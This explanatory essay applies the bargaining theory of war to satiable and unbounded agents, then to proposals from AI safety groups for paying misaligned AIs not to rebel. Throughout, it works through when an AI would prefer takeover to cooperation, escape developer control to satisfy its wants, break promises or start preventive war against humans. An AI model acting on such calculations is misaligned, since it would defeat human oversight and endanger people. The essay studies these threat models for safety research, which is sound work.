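# Why negotiated settlements between satiable and unbounded agents may fail to hold

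## Bargaining under the threat of war, and what a difference in appetite changes

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, seeks to explain why rivals fight over things they could have divided. It treats war as part of a negotiation. Either side can always stop negotiating and fight, so each compares any offer with what it could expect to get by fighting. Most of the literature concerns states, governments and rebels, but the models require only two agents, human or not, with something to divide and a way to fight over it.

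Nearly all of these models assume that both sides always want more, which describes some agents poorly. A *satiable agent* wants a certain amount of resources and gains nothing from holding more. A *maximizer*, or unbounded agent, always gains from more. When one of each claims the same resources, the satiable agent can give up most of them at no loss to itself. That seems to make a settlement easy to reach, but it is much less clear whether the maximizer will then leave the satiable agent alone. This pairing matters in AI safety. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research group Forethought, recommends training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, so that a misaligned system would prefer a modest payment to a gamble on rebellion.

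### The puzzle of costly war

Historians have often explained wars by what somebody wanted. Germany wanted an empire, or Saddam Hussein wanted his neighbors' territory, and the prize seemed worth fighting for. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, call this the traditional paradigm and report that a different one has replaced it in the field's widely used textbooks. They trace the new one mainly to the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell.

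In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight when they could agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce and keep what the fighting would destroy. Even a victor who comes out well ahead would have gained more this way. Wanting the territory therefore does not by itself explain the war. An explanation has to show why two sides that both expected losses from fighting did not settle on terms they would both have preferred. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge these losses and leaders who make others bear them, though he thought both kinds mattered in practice. Lake and Wan still regard doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the main challenge to the theory.

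His model has two states, A and B, and a territory of size 1. A holds a share x and B holds the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side pays a cost, written c_A and c_B. War is thus a *costly lottery*. A's *fight value*, meaning what it can expect from going to war now, after the losses of war, is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

and B's, by the same steps, is 1 − p − c_B. A prefers peace whenever x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers peace whenever its own share, 1 − x, is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x being less than p + c_B. Every division between those two limits beats war for both sides. This set of divisions is the *bargaining range*, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war.

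Fearon illustrates the point with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than that. In whole dollars, any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Slantchev (2014) shows in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on the same model, that the initial division of territory does not affect whether peace is possible. The two fight values add up to less than 1, so at most one side can prefer war to the existing border, and if one does, the other would rather move the border than fight. Even a side that is certain to lose keeps some leverage, because it can still inflict losses on the winner.

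The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. The thing at stake must be divisible enough that some feasible split falls within the range. And neither side can be risk-seeking. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

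The more common attitude is *risk aversion*, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. It arises when each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. A risk-averse agent dislikes both the damage and the uncertainty of war, so risk aversion tends to widen the range. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue that a range exists in this case too, because each side can be offered a share equal to its chance of winning. A risk-averse agent likes a certain half of the territory at least as well as an even chance of all of it, and peace also spares it the damage of fighting. Fearon adds that if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when war does no damage.

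### Why rivals fight anyway

If the range exists and two rational sides still go to war, they either did not find a deal inside it or did not trust one. Fearon offers an explanation for each.

Fearon argues that the sides fail to find a deal because each has private information and incentives to misrepresent it. Each knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. Neither has much reason to believe the other, since each gains by exaggerating its strength in a negotiation or hiding it before an attack. In the $100 example, if both sides feel certain of victory, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Fearon also added free announcements to his model. He found that, so long as the rival does not choose its demand at random, they change neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a side would make whichever announcement led the rival to demand the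 least.

He finds the pattern in the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence, put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Japan could not talk Russia out of its confidence, because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

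Two sides can distrust each other even when neither has any secrets. In a *commitment problem*, a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it from doing so. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived in peace than face a gunfight. With an effective sheriff, they could leave each other alone. Without one, neither can believe the other's promise. The prospect of many future dealings does not help, because a man who trusts wrongly once may not live to retaliate. Each gunslinger already knows exactly what the other wants. Their distrust comes from what each could gain by cheating, so better information about character would not remove it.

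Fearon also allowed that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. He found this a less compelling explanation for war, since rivals can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia dons apparently have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this case is also a commitment problem. Suppose that a territory must go whole to one side. War gives it to A with probability p and destroys some of its value. A lottery with the same odds gives each side the same chance and destroys nothing, so both prefer the lottery. But the loser of the draw can still go to war. Powell compares this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

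### A satiable agent across the table

Fearon's two states may differ in strength and in what war costs them, but both would like the whole territory. Schultz and Goemans (2019) argue in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war* that real states seldom act that way. States could in principle bargain over all of their combined land, but historically they have disputed well-bounded pieces of it. They attribute this to limited aims, meaning that more land would bring a state little benefit or would cost too much to absorb and control. A satiable agent is the extreme case of an agent with limited aims.

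Take a stock of resources of size 1, a maximizer M that holds x, and a satiable agent S that holds the rest, y = 1 − x. Their utilities, the numbers that measure how well an outcome serves each of them, are:

- for M: x
- for S: min(y/0.2, 1), meaning y/0.2 or 1, whichever is smaller

S's utility rises linearly from 0, when it holds nothing, to 1 at its *satiation point*, a 0.2 share of everything, and stays at 1 for any larger share. M matches what Forethought calls a risk-neutral AI. S is close to Forethought's risk-averse AI, whose utility also has a ceiling but approaches it gradually. Real agents may or may not be satiable in so strict a sense.

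The numbers in this example are invented. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war destroys a fifth of the resources, so the winner takes 0.8 of the original total and the loser gets nothing. Powell also expresses the damage of war as a fraction d of the prize, so a maximizer with probability p of winning values fighting at p(1 − d).

When both agents are maximizers, each has a fight value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and will accept nothing less. If one gets x, the other gets 1 − x, so they can settle on any x between 0.4 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The width of that range, 0.2, is the fifth that war would have destroyed.

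Now put S in place of the second maximizer. M's calculation stays the same, so the lower limit on x is still 0.4. S's calculation runs as follows:

1. If S wins, it holds 0.8, four times what it needs, and its utility is 1.
2. If S loses, it holds nothing, and its utility is 0.
3. Its fight value is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
4. Peace gives S at least that much when y/0.2 is 0.5 or more, so when y is at least 0.1.
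5. Since x = 1 − y, the upper limit on x is 0.9.

The bargaining range now runs from x = 0.4 to x = 0.9. S is fully satisfied with a share of 0.2, so it gives up nothing that matters to it as long as x is no higher than 0.8. Between 0.8 and 0.9, S gets less than 0.2 but still does better than it would by fighting.

Measured in resources, war gives each agent 0.4 on average. S would nevertheless accept a certain 0.1 instead, because winning 0.8 is no better for S than winning 0.2, and losing leaves it with nothing. S would accept the same 0.1 even if the war destroyed nothing, since a victorious S would not miss the lost fifth.

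| Share of resources that war destroys | Two maximizers can settle with x at | M and S can settle with x at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

S's limited appetite matters most when war would do little damage, because two maximizers would then have almost no settlements that both prefer to war. Nearly all the room to bargain comes from that limited appetite. It adds nothing when war would be ruinous, since the damage alone is reason enough to settle. Fearon's cost terms already allow for this because he measures the cost of war against what a side could gain from it. A side with little to gain therefore has high costs in his model even if it expects little damage.

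M and S should therefore find a peaceful division more easily than two maximizers would. Their range of acceptable divisions is two and a half times as wide, and some of it remains even if they greatly overestimate their strength. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, two maximizers would each demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, for a total of 1.12, which is more than there is to divide. M would still demand 0.56, but S would demand only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so both would accept any x from 0.56 to 0.86. Even if both were certain of victory, M would demand 0.8 and S 0.2, which add up to exactly the whole. Mutual overconfidence therefore doesn't prevent agreement here, as it does in the $100 bargain, provided that each side knows what the other wants.

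The other consequence is worse for S, because M can push it down to very little. Where in the range a deal lands depends on who can make a final offer. Under an ultimatum, as Baliga and Sjöström note, the side that must respond gets the smallest share that it weakly prefers to war. Powell explains that the responder does no better than by fighting, so everything that peace saves goes to the side that made the offer. M could demand at most 0.6 from another maximizer, but it can demand 0.9 from S. That leaves S with 0.1, which is half of what would satisfy it and no better for it than going to war.

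If S makes the offer, it has to leave M at least 0.4. It could try to keep the other 0.6, but it has no use for more than 0.2 and loses nothing by giving M the rest. The natural settlement is therefore x = 0.8. S then has all it wants, and M has as much as it would hold after winning a war, without the risk of losing one. In this example, the division leaves neither side worse off than war, whatever the odds. If p is M's chance of winning, the bargaining range runs from 0.8p to 0.8 + 0.2p, which always includes 0.8.

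But the upper limit rises with p, M's chance of winning. At even odds, S would fight rather than accept less than 0.1. If p were 0.9, S would accept as little as 0.02. M might therefore have no wish to fight over the settlement at 0.8 but still have reason to reopen it, since S would concede more rather than go to war. The calculations so far describe a single division at a single moment, with fixed odds. Powell derived a condition for when a change in strength is large and fast enough to cause war between fully informed sides. Nothing guarantees that M and S will avoid meeting that condition, so a deal that both would accept today could still fail later.

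## The view that a limited appetite makes peace cheap

An agent that wants little gains little by fighting for more, so a rival can secure its cooperation with small concessions. Small concessions should still be enough as the agent grows stronger, because better odds in a war matter little to an agent that already has nearly everything it wants. The most detailed version of this argument comes from AI safety, where the satiable agent is a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) and the developers are trying to keep it from rebelling.

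### What it costs to pay off a satiable AI

According to Forethought, if a misaligned AI openly pursues its own goals, its developers will modify it or shut it down. It may therefore have little to lose, and even a risky rebellion may be its best option. Developers could change this by paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money on its own goals, subject to some vetting. An AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its payments.

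If the AI is a maximizer, it would have to be offered an enormous share of resources. If it sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it will refuse any offer of less than half the universe, even a guaranteed one. Forethought also worries that an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to seize the rest, and that it might not believe the offer in the first place.

Forethought therefore recommends training AIs toward a different utility function:

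u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α determines how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Utility starts at 0 and climbs toward 1 without ever reaching it. With α = 0.01, the value used in most of Forethought's examples, utility is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, so the rest of the universe can add only 0.02.

Suppose that this AI has a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels and will have nothing if it fails. Its developers offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it puts the chance that they will really pay at just 51%. It compares its options as follows:

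1. Rebellion is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, since success brings a utility of practically 1.
2. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. Cooperation is better if 1 − e^(−0.01x) is greater than 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98.
4. This requires x to be greater than 100 × ln 51, which is about $393.18.

Forethought puts the price at about $394, and the AI would prefer a 51% chance of that amount to a 50% chance of the universe. The equivalent wage is roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

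Forethought admits that this preference may seem a little silly, but the argument also works for far less risk-averse AIs. With α at 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it behaves much like a maximizer when the stakes are small. It would agree not to rebel for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a superintelligent worker could easily earn. Making an AI too easy to satisfy causes a different problem. If $10 were nearly all it wanted, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

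In general, the smallest offer that will keep a satiable agent from rebelling is (1/α) × ln(q/(q − s)), where q is the chance that the agent receives what it was offered and s is the chance that rebellion succeeds. For a maximizer, the smallest such offer is s/q of everything. The table applies both formulas with α = 0.01, assuming that rebellion destroys nothing.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that the developers pay | Price for Forethought's AI | Price for a maximizer |
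|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% | 99% | $71 | 51% of the universe |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% of the universe |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | 99% of the universe |

If the developers are almost sure to pay, raising the AI's chance of victory from 50% to 98% increases its price by less than $400. Paying the AI also doesn't make it bolder. Under this utility function, extra wealth shrinks the term e^(−αw) by the same proportion in every outcome, so the AI makes the same choices between gambles whether it is rich or poor. Forethought calls this *constant absolute risk aversion* and recommends it partly for this reason. Outsiders would also find it hard to lure the AI away. If it thinks they have a 50% chance of keeping their word and its developers have a 51% chance, it will choose $394 from the developers over the whole universe from the outsiders.

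But no payment is large enough once the AI thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might reach this point. It hopes to make deals earlier, with AIs that have reason to suspect an apparent chance to take over is a test, and to use those AIs' work to align the more powerful ones. Such a peace would be cheap as long as the satiable side had some real chance of losing a war.

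### Wants that AIs may already have

Developers would have to deliberately train an AI to have the limited appetite Forethought describes. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers wants that training may produce by accident. For example, an AI might come to care about getting a high score from whatever grades its work, and its developers could give it that score. Even if the AI wanted them to use the score to update the model, they could calculate the update and never deploy the updated model.

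Redwood compares such wants to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat, though it is not a moral motive. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to get food, and stable societies try not to put them in that position. Similarly, an AI with an easily satisfied want becomes dangerous when its best way to satisfy it is to escape its developers' control.

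Under the proposed method, developers first run experiments to find a reward that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that take few resources to provide. They then give it that reward after every task, unless they catch it undermining their control. If all of its unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving the reward. An AI that was 90% confident of this would need a chance of success above 89%.

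Redwood names several ways in which this could fail:

- The AI may also have ambitious goals that it has not revealed. If its unwanted motives are 90% cheap and 10% ambitious, satisfying the cheap ones leaves the ambitious ones to guide most of what it does, though it would still fear losing its reward.
- It may be confident of winning, rightly or wrongly.
- It may not believe that the developers will pay, since they control so much of what it sees.
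- Training a satisfied AI to work hard may cause it to adapt, so that cheap rewards no longer satisfy it.

Redwood does not expect the method to work on AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. Its main hope is to get honest help from earlier systems, whose work people can't easily check. The biggest obstacle at present may be finding out what an AI wants. When Redwood's author, Alex Mallen, tried a version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, and he was unsure how far to take this at face value.

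In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, Alexa Pan (2026) is less than 80% confident that people and early misaligned AIs will have a large and clearly recognizable range of deals that both prefer to conflict. Human negotiators may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. A jump in capabilities could take an AI from being too weak for a deal to be necessary to being too strong for one to be possible. And when a want takes very little to satisfy, it may be wrong to leave it unsatisfied, but if developers satisfy it unconditionally, they have less left to offer in exchange for good behavior. This last problem creates a tension in the view that a limited appetite makes peace cheap, because giving an AI what it wants deters rebellion only if the AI would lose it by rebelling.

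### Who has to pay whom

Forethought and Redwood both propose paying the satiable party: humans keep nearly everything and give the AI a small share. In the running example, the satiable agent S must instead pay the maximizer M to leave it alone. A satiable AI that wanted to live beside an insatiable power would be in the same position, paying the prices in the last column of the table, where $394 becomes 98% of the universe.

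M would also demand a lot for small favors. Forethought considers a task that would reduce an AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. The risk-averse AI in its example would do the task for $1.99, but a risk-neutral one would want almost 2% of the universe. If S wanted M to give up a weapon that improved M's odds by one percentage point, M would want something on the scale of what the risk-neutral AI wants.

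S can nevertheless give M up to 0.8, twice M's fight value of 0.4, at no loss to itself. The size of such a transfer makes it very unattractive to humans but hardly matters to S. Forethought's other worries still apply: the transfer could put M in a position to take the rest, and M may not believe that S will make it.

Distrust quickly raises the share that an agent will demand. Suppose that S starts with everything and that M gets nothing if S breaks its word. If M thinks there is a 51% chance that S will keep its word, M will want a promise of at least 0.4/0.51, or about 0.78, which is almost all that S can spare. If M's trust falls below 50%, S has to give up part of the 0.2 that it needs. With the roles reversed, S would accept a promise of 0.1 if it fully trusted M, and only 0.196 if its trust were 51%. S has a good answer to M's doubts, since it gains nothing by keeping resources it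 can't use, but this will persuade M only if M already knows that S is satiable.

Forethought's AI and M also differ in how much they still have to gain after the payment. Once it has its $394, Forethought's AI could gain at most another 0.02 of utility from conquering the universe. M, once it holds 0.8, values the last 0.2 exactly as much as any other fifth. S's limited appetite explains why S would accept little in return for keeping the peace, but it gives M no reason to keep it.

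### Why a maximizer might leave something behind

M could still have reasons of its own to hold back. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when a superintelligence that wants ever more resources and cares nothing for humans would stop short of taking everything they have. In his main example, it wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and stealing it is cheaper than buying it. Thompson builds four models, each with humans in a weaker position than the last.

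In the first case, humans can punish theft. The superintelligence trades if punishing it would harm humans less than accepting the loss. If punishing it would harm them more, they will not do so, and the superintelligence steals.

In the second case, the thief is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient thief therefore takes a moderate amount so that they stay. Thompson calls this skimming.

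The third model removes the rivals. The superintelligence can now take whatever it likes, but people who lose everything have no reason to produce as much again. It can seize everything now for a gain of G and get only a smaller amount g in each later period, or it can collect a tax of T in every period. G is larger than T, and T is larger than g. Its *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much it values the next period against the present one. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth G + δg/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

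δ(G − g) ≥ G − T

For example, with invented values of 10 for G, 6 for T and 2 for g, the superintelligence taxes as long as δ is at least 0.5. The same condition applies to skimming in the second model. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

In the last model, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Humans respond by producing only enough for their own use. The superintelligence cannot steal zinc that nobody has made, but it can pay for zinc in advance. It does so if it is patient enough to value the later delivery above what it would get by ignoring humans.

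Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. People may still be badly off if they avoid that outcome. He allows that a patient superintelligence might enslave humans and keep them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

These results depend on the weaker side making something that the stronger side would otherwise lose. Thompson assumes that humans keep a comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence is better than humans at making zinc, it gains by leaving the zinc to them and spending its own capacity on harder problems. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that this does not make humans safe, because comparative advantage gives the strong a reason to trade for what the weak produce, but not to leave them the land and energy they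 use to produce it. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and let them keep their land, but the land could have been worth more to the settlers than the trade. Likewise, a superintelligence might gain more by using $77 worth of sunlight itself than by leaving it to Earth.

The objection is, in effect, that g is not smaller than T. If M can use what it seizes at least as well as the previous owner did, its later income does not fall below what it could have collected in tax. M then does better by seizing everything, however patient it is, because it also gets the initial gain. Under Thompson's argument, S would therefore be safe only if it used its 0.2 to produce something that M could not produce as well for itself. In the running example, S just holds a stock of resources, so M would lose no future income by taking them.

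### Whether a satiable agent stays satisfied

All of this assumes that S has a satiation point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an advanced AI probably would not have one, in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but does not stockpile oxygen at home. The same person may also want to keep improving the world for as long as there are easy ways to do it, and that second want makes the person insatiable even though the first can be satisfied. Likewise, if an AI has many complicated wants and even one of them can never be satisfied, it will have a use for all the resources in the universe.

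Wanting more is not the same as being willing to fight for it, though. Suppose that S has a small second want with no limit, so that its utility is

0.99 × min(y/0.2, 1) + 0.01 × y

S is now insatiable and would take any resources it could get without giving anything up. But a peaceful share of 0.2 gives it a utility of 0.992, and winning a war, which leaves it with a share of 0.8, gives it 0.998. It would choose war over that peaceful share only if its chance of winning were above 99.4%. At even odds, it would still accept a share as small as about 0.1 instead of war.

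The second want makes little difference here because it can never add more than 0.01. If its value kept growing with every additional galaxy, it could come to outweigh everything else. Forethought argues for a utility function with a ceiling for the same reason: without one, some prize is always large enough to make an AI rebel. So if an endless want can become large, or if the AI can take what it wants at almost no risk, that one want undermines the argument that a small concession is enough to keep the peace.

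Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI might never be certain it had succeeded. Even if it wanted only to paint one car red, it could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red. Forethought considers two related worries and answers both by arguing that rebellion is itself a gamble.

One worry is that an AI that accepts a settlement would live in a world it does not control. If it cares about the number of paperclips in the world, other people's unpredictable choices could change that number, and taking over would remove the uncertainty. Forethought calculates that if a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, and there were no such uncertainty, the AI would cooperate in exchange for enough resources to make 392.95 paperclips. With any amount of uncertainty, enough for 393.18 would suffice. The difference is small because the AI faces the same uncertainty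 if it rebels and fails as it does if it cooperates.

The other worry is that the AI would rebel to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought supposes a 20% risk of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent entirely and that payment would only soften. If the AI rebels, it fails half the time, leaving a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. If it cooperates, it goes unpaid 49% of the time, leaving a 9.8% chance. The AI cares so much about softening the catastrophe that it chooses to cooperate.

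These calculations show that a wish for safety does not always favor war, but they again depend on the AI considering payment more likely than victory. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a superintelligence, which could be nearly certain of winning. Forethought's answers would not restrain such an AI.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument about adding up wants a simplification. More fundamentally, they believe that planning that pushes toward a goal without limit has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little, stops, and avoids building anything that would push harder. They expect training for laziness to produce a superficial fix that would not survive as an AI became more capable and modified itself. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that an AI content to do little work might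 find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI to do the job.

Laziness and satiability are different. A lazy agent dislikes effort and may not care how hard its successor works. A satiable agent has something to lose if its successor starts a war, so it has a reason to build a cautious one. An agent can also be rational without always wanting more resources. The standard theory of expected utility requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are about, so an agent can care about how it acts, or about a small part of the world. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without ever trying to acquire more computers.

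Forethought argues that the utility function it proposes would also survive reflection. An AI with this function satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, so it would never accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a favorable gamble once but accept a hundred independent rounds of it, which might persuade them to stop being risk-averse. Forethought's AI would refuse the hundred rounds too. Each round multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by the same factor, so a gamble that lowers the AI's expected utility once lowers it further with every repetition.

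These replies show that an agent can be both rational and satiable, but not that training will produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research, and they do not prove that a satiable superintelligence is impossible. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments, language models trained to avoid risk in small gambles mostly, though imperfectly, avoided it at astronomically high stakes too. That is some evidence against the surface-patch prediction, at least for current models. But developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to rely on its risk aversion extending to those as well. The same uncertainty affects deals an AI makes while humans can still shut it down. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical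 reason to honor such a deal. A satiable one would gain little by breaking it, provided that it was still satiable after becoming more capable.

Even an AI that stays satiable may want more resources than it needs to be satisfied, so that it can defend what it has. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gathers matter and builds defenses forever in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. They also point out that a satisfied AI could still regard humans as a threat, since humans might build a rival superintelligence.

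S faces a threat much closer than distant aliens, because it has to live beside M, which will always have a use for S's last 0.2. If S could protect that 0.2 better with a share of 0.5 than with the 0.2 alone, it has a use for the surplus. Giving the surplus to M would weaken S's defenses and strengthen the one agent S needs them against. A settlement that gives M 0.8 leaves S no worse off only if the division of resources has no effect on who would win the next war.

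## The view that shifting power breaks the settlement

The odds of winning a war can change even if both sides keep to the division they agreed on. One economy may grow faster than the other, or one side may finish a new weapon. The stronger side will then ask for better terms, and the weaker side will have to accept them or fight with a worse chance than before. If the weaker side sees this coming, it may start a *preventive war*, attacking while its chances are still good.

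Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. If the same logic applies to M and S, their settlement faces a commitment problem, because a promise made under the current balance of power may not be kept once that balance shifts.

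### What a rising side can promise

Powell worked out when this fear leads to war. In his model, the two sides divide a new supply of resources, of size 1, in every period, like a yearly harvest. Either side can start a war in any year, and the winner takes every harvest from then on, less the fraction d that war destroys. Both sides know the odds of winning and how they will change. They can agree to divide this year's harvest but cannot commit to a division of later ones.

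Let V be the value of this harvest and all later ones, which is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Let D be the declining side's fight value now. Let R be the rising side's fight value now, and R′ its fight value next year, when its odds have improved. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The declining side will keep the peace only if it expects to get at least D.
2. This year, the rising side can give it the whole harvest, which is worth 1.
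3. Next year, the rising side could get R′ by fighting, so it will not accept less. It can therefore credibly promise at most V − R′ from the harvests that remain.
4. That promise is worth δ(V − R′) today, so the best offer that the declining side can believe is worth 1 + δ(V − R′).
5. If D is greater than this, the declining side does better by fighting now.

Since this harvest and all later ones add up to V, 1 + δV is equal to V. Using this and subtracting R from both sides turns the condition for war into

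δR′ − R > V − (R + D)

War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace saves. The shift is the yearly growth in what the rising side could get by fighting. The surplus is everything there is to divide, minus what the two sides could get by fighting. The rising side would like to promise more, since a war would hurt it too, but it has no way to stop itself from using its new strength.

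If both sides are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, a single harvest hardly matters and the condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning.

### A shift against a maximizer and a shift against S

In the running example, war destroys a fifth of the resources, so a patient maximizer will fight if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose each side now has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the rival's will rise by 0.3, to 0.8. The rival could then secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of every harvest by threatening war. That would leave at most 0.36 for the declining side, which can get 0.4 by fighting now. If the rise were only 0.2, the rival could secure 0.56 and leave 0.44, and the peace would hold. Less patient agents can tolerate a larger shift, because the harvest they receive now counts for more.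 With δ at 0.9, the threshold is about 0.33.

This calculation gives the declining side the best deal its rival could credibly offer. In effect, the declining side sets the terms and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If S is the declining side, it never needs to fight. Even when M is certain to win, war gives M at most 0.8 of each harvest, so S can always keep 0.2.

S is so secure here because, with these invented numbers, war destroys exactly as much as S needs. If war destroyed only 2% and M's odds were about to rise by 0.45, M could later secure 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. That would leave S with 0.069, a utility of 0.345. S can get 0.5 by fighting now, so it would attack even though it sets the terms. The table shows how much a rival's odds would have to rise for a patient agent to fight, starting from even odds and with the declining side setting the terms.

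| Share of resources that war destroys | A declining maximizer fights if its rival's odds rise by more than | S fights if M's odds rise by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | never |

S loses almost all of this protection if M sets the terms. Suppose again that war destroys a fifth and M's odds will rise by 0.3. After the rise, S will have only a 20% chance of winning, so M can offer it a share of just 0.04, which gives it a utility of 0.2. War now is worth 0.5 to S, so a patient S attacks. M also does badly, because war gives it 0.4, whereas it could keep 0.9 of every harvest if S could count on receiving the other 0.1.

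M also can't do much to compensate S in advance. M could hand over this year's entire harvest, but S has no use for more than a fifth of it. If δ is 0.9, a year of complete satisfaction makes up for a rise of only about 0.056 in M's odds. S would be easier to compensate if it could store the rest somewhere M couldn't seize it. Powell observes more generally that a side with more bargaining power can absorb a larger shift against it, because it gets more of what peace saves.

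If S is the one growing stronger, M has much less to fear, because S can take its full 0.2 and leave M with 0.8, however strong S becomes. M would have a reason to attack first only if it were almost sure to win and war did little damage. For example, with a 95% chance of victory and 2% destroyed, M could expect 0.931 from an immediate war, which is more than 0.8. In most other cases, the satiable agent is the one with a motive for preventive war.

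### Why M may keep getting stronger

M and S also use resources differently because their appetites differ. S can consume everything it produces, while M can reinvest all its output to produce more. A small difference in growth rates compounds over the years into a large difference in strength.

Suppose that M and S start with equal forces and that each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined forces. M's forces grow by 5% a year while S's stay the same. After about 28 years, M's forces are four times as large as S's, and its chance of winning has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. After about 60 years, they are 19 times as large, and its chance is 0.95. Steady growth can therefore produce both of the increases used above without a surprise weapon.

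S can build up its defenses if it foresees the danger, and M's growth may slow as it runs out of unclaimed resources or better ways to use those it has. But S would have to match M's growth for as long as it continued, and would gain only safety from the effort, while M would be growing anyway.

### AI as the rising side

Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Powell's argument to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and bargaining models explain little about such a contest. As AI moves from rough parity toward that level of strength, he expects it to become steadily more likely to win a war, which would make humanity the declining side.

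He gives three reasons to expect this, and the last two could make the change abrupt:

- *Scaling laws* describe how the accuracy of language models improves predictably with more data and computing power. Companies have a financial incentive to keep adding both.
- *Emergent capabilities* are abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. A model that fails a task completely may be followed by a larger one that can do it.
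- *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving AI systems. Each advance could then speed up the next one.

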